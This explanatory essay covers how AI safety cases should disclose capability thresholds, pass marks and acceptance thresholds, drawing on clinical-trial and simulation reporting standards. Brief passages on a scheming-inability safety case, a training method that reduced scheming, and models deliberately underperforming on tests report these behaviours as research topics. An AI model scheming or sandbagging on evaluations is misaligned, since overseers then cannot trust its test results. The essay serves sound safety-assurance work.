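# Disclosure of key parameters and thresholds in AI safety cases

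## What a safety case is and which numbers decide it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and petrochemical sites, usually before a major decision such as whether to build or operate, and a regulator or other reviewer then checks the reasoning. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The conclusion often depends on a few numbers that readers need in order to check the argument, such as how many people might try to misuse a model, what test score counts as dangerous, and how much risk is tolerable.

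Every safety case has three basic parts. A claim is a statement the developer wants others to accept, such as "this model is safe enough to release". Evidence consists of observable facts, such as test results or records of expert judgement. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim, usually by breaking a large claim into smaller ones. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add the objective (the standard the system has to meet) and the scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

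### Where the practice came from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally told companies which design rules to follow. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to examine their own systems thoroughly. Defence, aerospace and software later adopted safety cases too. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but their record is hard to measure and there is little empirical evidence either way. Some engineers warn of false assurance.

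*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) set out an early framework for AI safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made safety cases a research agenda the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks (their published policies on which risks they test for and how they respond). Practice has moved more slowly than research. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) found in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that frontier developers still do not give customers a safety case for the model as a component. In their example, a robot maker that wants an AI agent to write its product code has nothing from the developer on which to base its own safety case.

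### Assumptions, parameters and thresholds

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of item a safety case depends on. A developer gives a new model 200 questions about fixing failed virus experiments, and the model gets 90 right, or 45%. The developer concludes that the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, and therefore that the risk of releasing it is acceptable.

An *assumption* is a statement the argument relies on without proving it. Here the developer assumes that the test brought out everything the model can do. Clymer and colleagues give other typical assumptions, such as that nobody can steal the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or that companies allowed to retrain the model will obey the terms of service.

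A *parameter* is a quantity whose value the argument uses. Suppose the developer estimates that 10 people a year would seriously attempt an attack, and that access to this model adds two in a million to each person's chance of killing 1,000 or more people. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of about 2 in 100,000 a year.

A *threshold* is a value or condition at which the verdict or the required action changes.

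Whether a claim is an assumption or a parameter depends partly on how much the developer is willing to write down. A developer who writes only "The model has no hidden ability" has stated an assumption, which readers can only accept or reject. Writing "Better prompting would add at most three points to the score" instead gives readers a parameter they can test.

### Capability threshold, pass mark and acceptance threshold

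The invented argument contains three thresholds, and published documents often run them together.

The *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will require more safeguards. It describes what a model can do in the world, such as "can substantially help a person with basic biology training to make a known pathogen". The *pass mark* is the test score the developer uses to decide whether a model has that ability, such as 50%. The *acceptance threshold* is the highest risk that counts as tolerable in the argument, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

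The model's score of 45% is under the pass mark of 50%, so the developer infers that the model is below the capability threshold. The developer estimates that a model below this threshold poses an added risk of 2 in 100,000 a year. That is a fifth of the acceptance threshold, so the developer releases the model.

Either inference can fail while the other holds. If the questions are harder than the laboratory work they stand in for, a model can score below the pass mark and still be dangerous. If the test is perfect but 100 people a year would attempt an attack rather than 10, a model with the same score adds a risk of 2 in 10,000, twice the developer's stated limit.

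The acceptance threshold matters at least as much as the other two, and published examples vary widely. Buhl and colleagues illustrate their template with a limit of one in ten million per year for an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% over the period of deployment for a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Both figures are examples, not recommendations. If the deployment lasts a year, the invented estimate of 2 in 100,000 is 200 times the first limit but only one-fiftieth of the second.

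In principle, the acceptance threshold should come first. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call it a risk threshold and describe how to derive a capability threshold from it. A company decides how much risk is acceptable, models how an ability could lead to harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. They still advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. That seems sensible, but if a company publishes a capability threshold without an acceptance threshold, outsiders can't tell why it was set at that level.

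The pass mark is the easiest of the three to misread. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a score above 50% on questions about bioweapon development, which they call a proxy task, meaning a safe stand-in for the dangerous activity. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of an ability to write code that spreads through a network and does damage 10% of the time. Readers need to know whether that 10% is a judgement about what would be dangerous in the world or a score on a particular test network, because a success rate on an undefended test network may be a poor guide to the rate on a defended one.

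### Where the notation puts these items

Safety engineers often draw their arguments as diagrams, and a common scheme for this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. By 2014 three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, according to figures that Feakins and colleagues cite. The current rules are in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021); the SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineering body. A rectangle holds a claim, a parallelogram describes a step of reasoning and a circle points to a piece of evidence. Three more elements hold what the claims depend on:

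- *Context* defines a term or limits the scope of a claim.
- An *assumption*, an oval marked A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.
- A *justification*, an oval marked J, gives the reason for making a claim or choosing an approach.

In the invented case, a context element on the top claim would define "acceptable" as at most 1 in 10,000 a year, and a justification would explain why that figure was chosen. The claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability would have its own context (the definition of the ability and the pass mark of 50%), its own justification, and an assumption about how well the test draws out what the model can do. Context and assumptions also apply to everything below the element they are attached to, while a justification applies only to its own element. To find out what a low-level claim assumes, a reader therefore has to check the elements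 above it in the diagram as well as those attached to the claim itself.

Putting an item in the wrong element of a safety case can hide it. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group gives the example of a claim that a system fails less than once in a million years, with the note "System has no common mode failures" filed as context. A common-mode failure is a single cause that disables several parts at once. The note should be filed as an assumption, because the claim can depend on it. For example, a system might have two backup channels, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same year is 1 in 4 million, and the claim holds. If just 1% of failures have a shared cause, the chance of losing both is about 5 in a million, five times the claimed limit.

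However, GSN does not require a stated acceptance threshold. The standard requires words like "effective", "appropriate" and "normal" to be defined "in verifiable terms", but it allows "safe" to remain undefined in the top claim because the rest of the argument shows what it means. This works well enough for the standard's example of a factory press, where the hazards are trapped hands and the reader can see a cage around the drive belts. For a general-purpose AI model, the list of hazards is open-ended, and the rest of the argument may not specify how much harm is too much.

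### What a reader needs to know about each number

Readers can't check a safety case from a number alone. The table lists six details about a number that decides the case, using the invented pass mark as an example.

| Detail | Entry for the invented pass mark |
|---|---|
| Value and unit | 50% of 200 questions correct, one attempt at each |
| Source | Average score of ten working virologists on the same questions |
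| When the developer set it | 1 March; testing began on 20 March |
| Uncertainty | With 200 questions, a score of 45% has a 95% range of about 38% to 52% |
| How far the conclusion depends on it | Five more points on the score would reverse the verdict |
| What follows if the model crosses it | No release without stronger safeguards and a new safety case |

A risk figure such as "0.1%" tells a reader very little without the period and the harm. Koessler and colleagues quote an American aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. They also quote British nuclear limits on the risk of death to a member of the public, under which a risk above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, the aviation limit works out to 3 in a million per year,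 which is looser than the lower nuclear limit even though the hourly figure is a thousand times smaller. The comparison is rough at best because the harms also differ.

The uncertainty row in the invented case would worry a careful reviewer because the range extends past the pass mark, so the developer cannot rule out a true score of 50% or more. With 2,000 questions, the range would shrink to about 43% to 47%, which would remove that doubt. But the range covers only the chance variation from which questions the developer asked. If the developer prompted the model badly, the error could be larger, and asking more questions would not reveal it.

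The fifth row is for a break-even value, the value of an input at which the conclusion would flip. For the number of attackers it is 50 a year, because 50 times two in a million equals the acceptance threshold. Finding such values is part of sensitivity analysis, which people who build computer simulations use to learn which inputs matter. The developer's guess of 10 attackers needs little defense if no expert thinks 50 is plausible, but if some experts do, the whole case depends on that guess.

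### Why the threshold has to come before the result

Suppose the developer publishes only a score of 45% and its verdict that the model has no dangerous ability. A year later, another model scores 62% and the developer gives the same verdict. Nobody can show that the developer contradicted itself, because it never said what score would indicate dangerous ability. If it had published a threshold of 50%, it would have to explain the second verdict.

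If the threshold isn't stated, it can also be changed after the results are in. If the first model had scored 52%, staff under pressure to release it might have sincerely decided that 55% had been the right threshold all along. Preventing such motivated reasoning is one of the main arguments Koessler and colleagues give for setting limits in advance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends that capability thresholds be agreed on during the design phase, "not debated during evaluation". Medical researchers similarly pre-specify the outcomes of a clinical trial. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a risk threshold should be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict.

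Koessler and colleagues warn that a firm limit on risk creates an incentive to produce low risk estimates. A developer that cannot change its limit of 1 in 10,000 can still make a failing case pass comfortably by revising the number of attackers from 60 to 10. So the parameters need the same dated record as the thresholds. A developer may also have a good reason to change a threshold later, such as finding wrong answers in a test. Readers can judge the reason if the old and new values and their dates are public.

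In a published 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind did not define the threshold for the harm it was ruling out. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause "severe harm" by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The outside reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praised the case as unusually explicit, but found no definition of severe harm in it. Elsewhere the company had written of incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and had said that society, not the company, should decide what counts. The reviewers replied that without a consensus in society, the developer must say what scale of harm it means. To proceed, they set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident.

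Publishing that threshold also let readers check the reviewers' argument. The company assumes that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. The reviewers dispute this by citing two accidents that involved no stealth. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024 cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, which is above the threshold. The trading error at Knight Capital in 2012 cost the firm a little over $460 million, which is below it. The first example is enough to support the objection, but the second is weaker than it looks, and readers could not have noticed this if "severe" had been left undefined.

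Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that missing thresholds are common. They separate descriptive claims (the model scores X% on a test) from normative ones (the model is safe enough), and judge disclosure to be poorest for normative claims. They write that when a company reports that outside testers found no added help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons "above threshold", it almost never publishes the test protocol or the rationale for the threshold. They base this on their judgement of the field, not on a count. They propose that researchers include a claim inventory, listing each safety claim in a paper with its scope, its uncertainty and the materials needed to evaluate it.

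### What researchers ask developers to state

Buhl and colleagues give the fullest early list of what a safety case should disclose. They want the developer to describe the system and its safeguards, who will have access, how long the case remains valid, what it assumes, which uses it does not cover and which later changes would require a new case. Their sample case allows for one year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, plus a margin for further training, and expires once the model has used up these allowances. They ask how the developer produced each piece of evidence, who verified it and how confident the developer is in each claim. They also want a defence of the capability thresholds, because following a framework does not show that the framework keeps risk acceptable. They accept that early cases may have to state their objectives in broad, qualitative terms,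 with numbers to follow as methods improve.

Assumptions seem to be a weak point in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework 10% for stating the assumptions behind its assurance processes and 0% for evidence that those processes are sufficient. It suggests that such a statement could cover, among other things, how often models deliberately underperform on tests and whether their written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers.

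Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think the AI literature has adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI developers tend to make the case at release, by arguing that tests found nothing bad. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes didn't crash. They ask developers to identify the hazards, set an acceptable level of risk, derive specific safety requirements and collect evidence from early design through to retirement. Developers should also document the residual risk, which is the risk left after all the safeguards, and name the person or body that accepts it. One of their examples is a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, reported as cutting scheming from over 10% to under 1%, which leaves a residual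 risk that someone has to accept.

The complaint about timing is somewhat harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who do describe the safety case as a living document that starts during development, though only briefly. The demand for a named owner of the residual risk does add to their account. How the critics would set the acceptable level of risk is less clear. They leave that choice to regulators, users and developers, and note that if existential catastrophe counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it would seem to rule out any release. To avoid this, they use the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a risk owner stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. This replaces a fixed limit with a judgement about costs, which an outside reader could check only if the developer published which safeguards it had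 rejected and what they would have cost.

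## Clinical trials: margins, cut-offs and outcomes fixed in advance

Medicine has some of the most developed rules for stating the numbers that will decide a result before anyone sees the data. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison, often the standard treatment, and compare the groups. The conclusion depends on choices such as which outcome counts, when doctors measure it and how large a difference matters. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the data can often find a favourable result. If they measure 20 independent outcomes of a useless treatment, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a real effect, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

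### What trial authors have to state

Two checklists set the norms. SPIRIT covers the protocol, the plan researchers write before a trial starts, and CONSORT covers the report of the results. *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items for the protocol, and *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 for the report. One group revised both lists together and matched their wording, which makes it easier to compare a trial's plan with its report.

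| Item | In the protocol (SPIRIT 2025) | In the report (CONSORT 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Registry, number and date, or the intended registry | Registry, number and date |
| Outcomes | Measurement, metric, method of aggregation and time point for each | The same details for each pre-specified outcome |
| Sample size | How the authors chose it, with all assumptions | The same |
| Early stopping | Interim analyses, stopping guidelines, who sees the interim results and who decides | Interim analyses, stopping guidelines and why the trial ended |
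| Changes | Version date, and plans for announcing amendments | Important changes after the start, with reasons |
| Extra analyses | Methods for subgroup and sensitivity analyses | The same, with pre-specified analyses marked off from later ones |

"Mean change in systolic blood pressure from the start of treatment to week 12" meets the requirement in the outcomes row, but "blood pressure" does not. Researchers who write only "blood pressure" could later choose from 32 possible results, given two pressures (systolic and diastolic), two metrics (final value and change), two ways of aggregating (the mean and the share of patients below a limit) and, say, four clinic visits.

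Stopping guidelines matter because repeated looks at the data raise the chance of a false positive. If researchers test an ineffective treatment five times at equal intervals, using the 5% level each time, and stop at the first positive result, they will conclude that it works about 14% of the time.

According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the committee that runs a trial should approve the protocol before any patients are assigned, and the full statistical analysis plan before the dataset closes for analysis. Authors may change these plans later, but each new version should record what changed, when and why.

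Neither checklist mentions the non-inferiority margin by name, although it can be the most important number in a trial. Authors have to say whether theirs is a non-inferiority trial. If it is, the margin should appear among the assumptions behind the sample size. The detailed rules are in a separate CONSORT extension, revised in 2012 (EQUATOR Network, *Update to CONSORT checklist for reporting noninferiority and equivalence trials*, 2013). Hopewell and colleagues have yet to align this extension with the 2025 list, and they tell authors to keep using it until they do.

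### How the margin decides the verdict

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is not much worse than the standard one. Doctors might accept a slightly less effective drug if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. The margin is the largest loss of effectiveness they would accept, so it is an acceptance threshold in the sense used for safety cases.

Suppose the new treatment succeeds in 410 of 500 patients (82%) and the standard one in 425 of 500 (85%). The difference is −3 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one such trial to another, is

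√(0.82 × 0.18/500 + 0.85 × 0.15/500) ≈ 0.0235, or 2.35 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −7.6 to +1.6 points. The new treatment passes if the whole interval lies above the negative of the margin. It therefore passes with a margin of 10 points, because −7.6 is above −10, but fails with a margin of 5. To tell whether the trial succeeded, a reader needs to know whether the margin was above or below 7.6 points.

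The result also depends on the confidence level. A 90% interval for the same data runs from about −6.9 to +0.9, so with a 7-point margin the treatment passes at 90% but fails at 95%. Rehal, Morris and colleagues (2016), in *Non-inferiority trials*, reviewed 168 such trials from leading medical journals. In 43% of them, the planned error rate was unclear or did not match the reported interval.

Readers can sometimes estimate a missing margin from the sample size. Suppose the authors expected both treatments to succeed in 85% of patients and wanted a 90% chance of passing if that was true. For *n* patients per group, the margin is then about

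(1.96 + 1.28) × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15/*n*).

A planned 268 patients per group implies a margin of 10 points, and 1,072 per group implies 5 points. The 500 per group in the example imply 7.3 points, so the treatment narrowly fails. But if the researchers needed only 450 per group and recruited 50 more to allow for drop-outs, the margin is 7.7 points and the treatment narrowly passes. On these assumptions, the estimate rules out a margin of 10 points, but it is too rough to show whether the treatment passes. This is one practical reason to publish all the assumptions behind a sample size.

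### Justifying the margin

Guidelines differ on how authors should justify a margin. According to Rehal and colleagues' comparison, the 2006 version of the CONSORT extension recommends a margin "preferably justified on clinical grounds", while the European Medicines Agency requires both clinical and statistical grounds. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2010 draft guidance describes a two-step method. Researchers first use past trials to estimate how much better the standard treatment is than a placebo, allowing for uncertainty. Doctors then judge how much of that benefit it would be acceptable for patients to lose.

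For example, past trials might show that the standard treatment adds 20 points to the success rate, with 12 points as a cautious estimate. If doctors insist on keeping at least half of the cautious figure, the margin is 6 points, and the new drug in the example fails. A 10-point margin would have allowed the drug to lose most of the 12 points. The choice of "at least half" is still a judgement, but readers can see it and dispute it. Few acceptance thresholds in the AI safety literature are derived this explicitly.

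Practice falls well short of the guidance. Of the 168 articles Rehal and colleagues reviewed, 98% stated the margin but fewer than half justified it, even though any attempt counted as a justification. Only 14 drew on earlier trials or statistical reviews to justify the margin. Of the trials reviewed, 79% concluded that the new treatment was non-inferior.

Authors also have to say which patients they counted. Analysing all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to is usually the cautious choice, but in a non-inferiority trial it can make a worse drug look acceptable. Suppose the standard treatment succeeds in 85% of patients and the new one in 75%. If a fifth of the patients assigned to the new drug switch to the standard one, that group's success rate rises to 77%, and the measured gap is 8 points instead of 10. Leaving out the patients who switched can introduce other biases,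 because they may differ from those who stayed. Guidelines therefore often recommend both analyses, but 39% of the articles reported only one.

### When authors disclose the margin

A public registry keeps dated versions of each entry, so it can show that researchers chose a margin before they saw the results, which a margin stated in the final paper does not. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked the main American registry for 266 non-inferiority trials completed between 2010 and 2015. Only 8 (3.0%) gave the margin at registration. Another 31 added it later, 20 of them after they had finished collecting their main data. The margin appeared in 94.2% of the published papers. Of 327 trials registered in 2022 and 2023, still only 9.2% gave the margin at registration.

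These figures do not show that researchers changed their margins. Only five trials gave a margin both at registration and in the paper. The two margins matched in all five, but these trials were probably run by unusually careful teams. Reinaud and colleagues did not search the trial protocols, which may have contained more margins. But they cite a 2015 study that compared protocols submitted to ethics committees with the published papers and found different margins in 9% of cases. They propose a compulsory registry field for the margin because they expect researchers to leave it out otherwise.

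### Cut-offs in diagnostic tests

The decisive number in a diagnostic test is the cut-off above which a result counts as positive. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items to include in reports on the accuracy of such tests. Researchers must define and explain the cut-off, "distinguishing pre-specified from exploratory", which means saying whether they chose it before or after seeing the data. They must do the same for the reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the condition. They should also give the intended sample size, any registration number and the location of the full protocol.

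*PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a dental adaptation, explains that researchers who choose the cut-off that performs best in their own data risk overestimating a test's accuracy. Part of that performance is due to chance and will not recur in another group of patients.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the size of this effect for a common depression questionnaire. The researchers drew simulated studies from a large database, chose the best cut-off in each, and compared its apparent accuracy with that of a fixed cut-off of 8 in the whole database. The chosen cut-offs overstated sensitivity (the share of depressed people the test catches) by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, 4.9 in samples of 200, 2.2 in samples of 500 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000.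 The share of healthy people whom the test correctly cleared hardly changed. An undisclosed choice of this kind therefore distorts results more in a small study than in a large one.

### COMPare: checking trials against their plans

Registration helps only if someone compares the plan with the paper. A team at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine did this for all 67 trials that five leading journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). For each trial, the team looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later one with a record of changes. If neither was available, they used the last registry entry from before the trial began. One researcher listed every planned outcome and searched the paper for it, a second checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it. Each trial took between one and seven hours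 to assess.

The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors declared the change. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had discrepancies.

| | Planned | Reported anywhere in the paper | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes | 97 | 78 | 19 |
| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 451 | 367 |

The papers also contained 365 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. Authors declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they added. (*Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* quotes slightly different COMPare totals, 354 missing and 357 added.)

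COMPare did not measure whether the changes made treatments look better, but Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that gives some evidence. Eight studies in the review checked how switching outcomes affected statistical significance, and found that it favoured significant outcomes in half of the trials. COMPare's totals also depend on a strict counting rule that treats each time point as a separate outcome. The 19 missing primary outcomes are harder to excuse, because a trial's main conclusion is based on its primary outcomes.

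The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. *Annals of Internal Medicine* and the *BMJ* published online all seven letters they received between them.

CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsers, yet the *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply. It added that readers could compare the paper, the registry and the protocol, but this had taken trained researchers up to seven hours. That journal and *JAMA* both blamed a lack of space for missing outcomes, although the trials reported several unplanned ones on average. Editors at *Annals* argued that plans can be wrong and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". Plans do sometimes need to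 change, but CONSORT allows changes as long as authors declare them.

Trial authors answered 20 of the 23 published letters, and Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analysed their replies in a second *COMPare* paper. Some authors pointed to protocols that outsiders could not see. One team objected to counting time points separately, but had reported 21 secondary outcomes that it did not specify before the trial began. Others said trials are hard work, or that their motives were good.

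PATHWAY-2, a trial of blood pressure drugs, had a better defence. Its researchers had published their analysis plan before they learned which patients had received which drug. This protects well against choosing outcomes to suit the results, but it does not excuse leaving the changes out of the paper, because readers who see only the final list of outcomes don't know there is anything to check.

COMPare mostly followed its own rules. It published its coding sheets and disclosed two outcomes that it had added to its study. Feedback on the sheets revealed two coding errors among 756 discrepancies.

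### Whether reporting guidelines improve reporting

The largest body of evidence is a Cochrane review that Hopewell and colleagues cite. It combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials and compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not. Endorsing journals had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items. Hopewell and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove endorsement caused the difference. Journals with careful editors may be more likely to endorse CONSORT, and may have published better reports anyway.

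Reporting of diagnostic test studies seems to have improved only slightly. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies published after the first STARD checklist of 2003 covered an average of 1.4 more of its items than earlier studies did. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 studies published in one radiology journal in 2015 and 2019. Fewer than 20% explained their intended sample size, and only one gave a registration number.

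Refusing to publish unregistered trials seems to have worked better than asking for complete reports. In September 2004, an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* credits this policy with a substantial rise in registrations, though some researchers still don't register. An editor can check for a registration number in seconds, but checking the outcomes takes hours, and COMPare suggests that journals often skip it. Checklists are probably still worth having, because they gave COMPare a public standard for judging the papers.

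### What carries over to AI safety cases

AI researchers have started to borrow from these rules. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI test results, cites Prep-eval, a protocol that Carro, Burnell and colleagues drafted in 2025 for pre-registering and reporting AI evaluations. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites SPIRIT, CONSORT and their extensions for medical trials of AI systems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, also cites CONSORT.

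The clinical trial practices of dating thresholds and labelling changes apply to AI safety cases with little adjustment, since a developer can record its pass mark before testing and publish any later change to it. The rule on stopping is also useful, because a developer that adjusts a model's safeguards, retests it and stops at the first pass is looking at the data repeatedly. It should therefore report how many rounds it ran.

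Registration is harder to copy in AI, which has no common registry where developers must list their tests and no group of editors who can refuse to publish unregistered results. A developer could deposit a dated plan with an outside body, but this would not reveal other tests it ran and never mentioned. The date would also be weaker evidence than in medicine that the plan came before the results. The older trials that Reinaud and colleagues studied took a median of 17 months from start to last main measurement, so a researcher could hardly run one in secret before registering it. An AI developer can run a set of questions in an afternoon, see a score of 45% and then register a pass mark of 50%. An outside tester could prevent this by holding back the questions until the developer has committed to a pass mark.

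AI tests also lack settled outcomes. Trials of heart drugs can count deaths in the same way for decades, while AI tests use proxies for real harm that become less informative as models improve. Developers will often have good reasons to replace a test, so a COMPare-style count of changes would include many innocent ones. Developers can make such changes easier to judge by running both the old and new tests on at least one model.

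Many AI tests have no control group and instead compare a model's score with a pass mark. This is closer to a diagnostic test than to a trial, so STARD is the better guide. But STARD is meant for studies in which researchers can find out who really has the condition. Developers usually have no safe way to find out whether a model really has a dangerous capability, so they can disclose the pass mark fully and still not know how often the result is wrong.

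Some AI studies have a control group. In an uplift study, researchers give one group access to a model and another group only ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how well each does at a task. CONSORT applies to these studies almost directly, and so does the logic of non-inferiority, because a developer that reports "no meaningful uplift" is claiming that the model's added help is below some margin. Suppose 12 of 40 people with the model complete the task, against 8 of 40 without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +29. This difference is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with the model adding 29 points to a novice's chance of success, so the claim fails if the margin is 10 points. The study would need about 340 people in each group to have a 90% chance of supporting the claim at that margin, assuming the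 model gave no help and a fifth of people succeeded in either group.

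## Computer simulations: reporting inputs and testing which ones matter

Researchers can't run a clinical trial of a national lockdown or a terrorist attack, so they estimate the effects with computer simulations. The risk estimate in the invented safety case, which multiplied the number of attackers by each one's added chance of success, is a very small simulation. A simulation's results depend on its inputs, but published papers often leave these out. *Strengthening the reporting of empirical simulation studies* (Monks, Currie and colleagues, 2018) cites a review of 27 models published in a specialist journal in one year. Only 8 came with the parameter values needed to reproduce the main results, and 16 included no equations. The paper also cites a test in which two experienced teams tried to reproduce a well-known forecasting paper. The teams' results matched each other but not the forecasting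 paper's, even after its authors had clarified their methods.

### What modellers should report about inputs

Ecologists developed the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts and Details) for agent-based models, which simulate many individuals, such as people or fish, following rules. The current version, by Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020), in *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models*, has seven elements in a fixed order:

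1. Purpose and patterns
2. Entities, state variables and scales
3. Process overview and scheduling
4. Design concepts
5. Initialization
6. Input data
7. Submodels

Parameter values belong under "Submodels", with their units, ranges and sources. "Input data" covers only time series that drive the model, such as daily rainfall. The first element includes patterns, which are observations that authors use to judge whether the model is realistic enough for its purpose. These patterns work like a pass mark for the model itself.

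*Describing simulation experiments* (Grimm, 2020), a supplement to ODD, covers calibration and sensitivity analysis, which ODD itself does not. Calibration means adjusting parameters until the output matches known data. Authors should list the parameters they adjusted, the ranges they tried, the data they wanted to match and how close a match had to be. In one example, researchers modelling a trout population kept only the parameter sets that predicted fish lengths to within about 10% of the observed values, then applied a 30% limit for the number of fish. The supplement also distinguishes between matching the calibration data and matching new data. This matters because a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any past record.

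STRESS, the checklist by Monks and colleagues, has 20 items and separate versions for three types of simulation. The STARS project on reproducible healthcare simulations reproduces the wording of one version. Authors have to list every input with its value or probability distribution, and give the sample size and dates of each data source. As an example, Monks and colleagues list the sources of three service times in an imaginary queue, so a reader can see which time has the weakest evidence. One comes from 125 observations, another from a published sample of 2,000, and the third from the opinions of three experts.

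STRESS also covers the random-number generators that many simulations use. A generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If authors report the generator, the seeds and the number of repeat runs, others can reproduce the results and check that they don't come from one lucky run. If the real data are confidential, authors should supply hypothetical data so that others can check that they have rebuilt the model correctly. An AI developer could likewise replace hazardous details with hypothetical ones, although outsiders could then check the calculation but not the conclusion.

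Health economists use simulations to estimate whether a treatment is worth its cost. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) Statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) contains their 28-item reporting checklist.

| Detail | ODD and its supplement | STRESS | CHEERS 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | Values, units and ranges | All inputs, with distributions and correlations | All inputs, with ranges and distributions (item 22) |
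| Sources | Literature, data, expert opinion or calibration | Each source, with sample size and dates | References for inputs (item 22) |
| Random numbers | Which processes are random and why; number of repeat runs | Generator, use of seeds, number of repeat runs | No separate item |
| Calibration | Parameters adjusted, ranges tried, data matched, closeness required | No separate item | No separate item, but item 17 covers validation |
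| Uncertainty | Inputs varied, ranges and method | Error in the outputs, but no item on sensitivity analysis | Methods (item 20) and effect on the findings (item 24) |

Of the three main checklists, only CHEERS has an item on how uncertainty in the inputs affects the findings. Husereau and colleagues strongly discourage using CHEERS to score studies, because nobody has validated a scoring system for it and the scores could be misleading.

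Two professional societies, ISPOR and the Society for Medical Decision Making, published guidance on building such models in 2012. It recommends a plain description for all readers and technical documentation detailed enough for an expert to evaluate the model and potentially reproduce it. Modellers may share the technical part under a confidentiality agreement. The guidance also says that when modellers know too little about a parameter, they should give it a wide range in the uncertainty analysis and never leave it out. This rule would be useful for AI risk estimates, where the least certain input is often the number of people who would attempt an attack.

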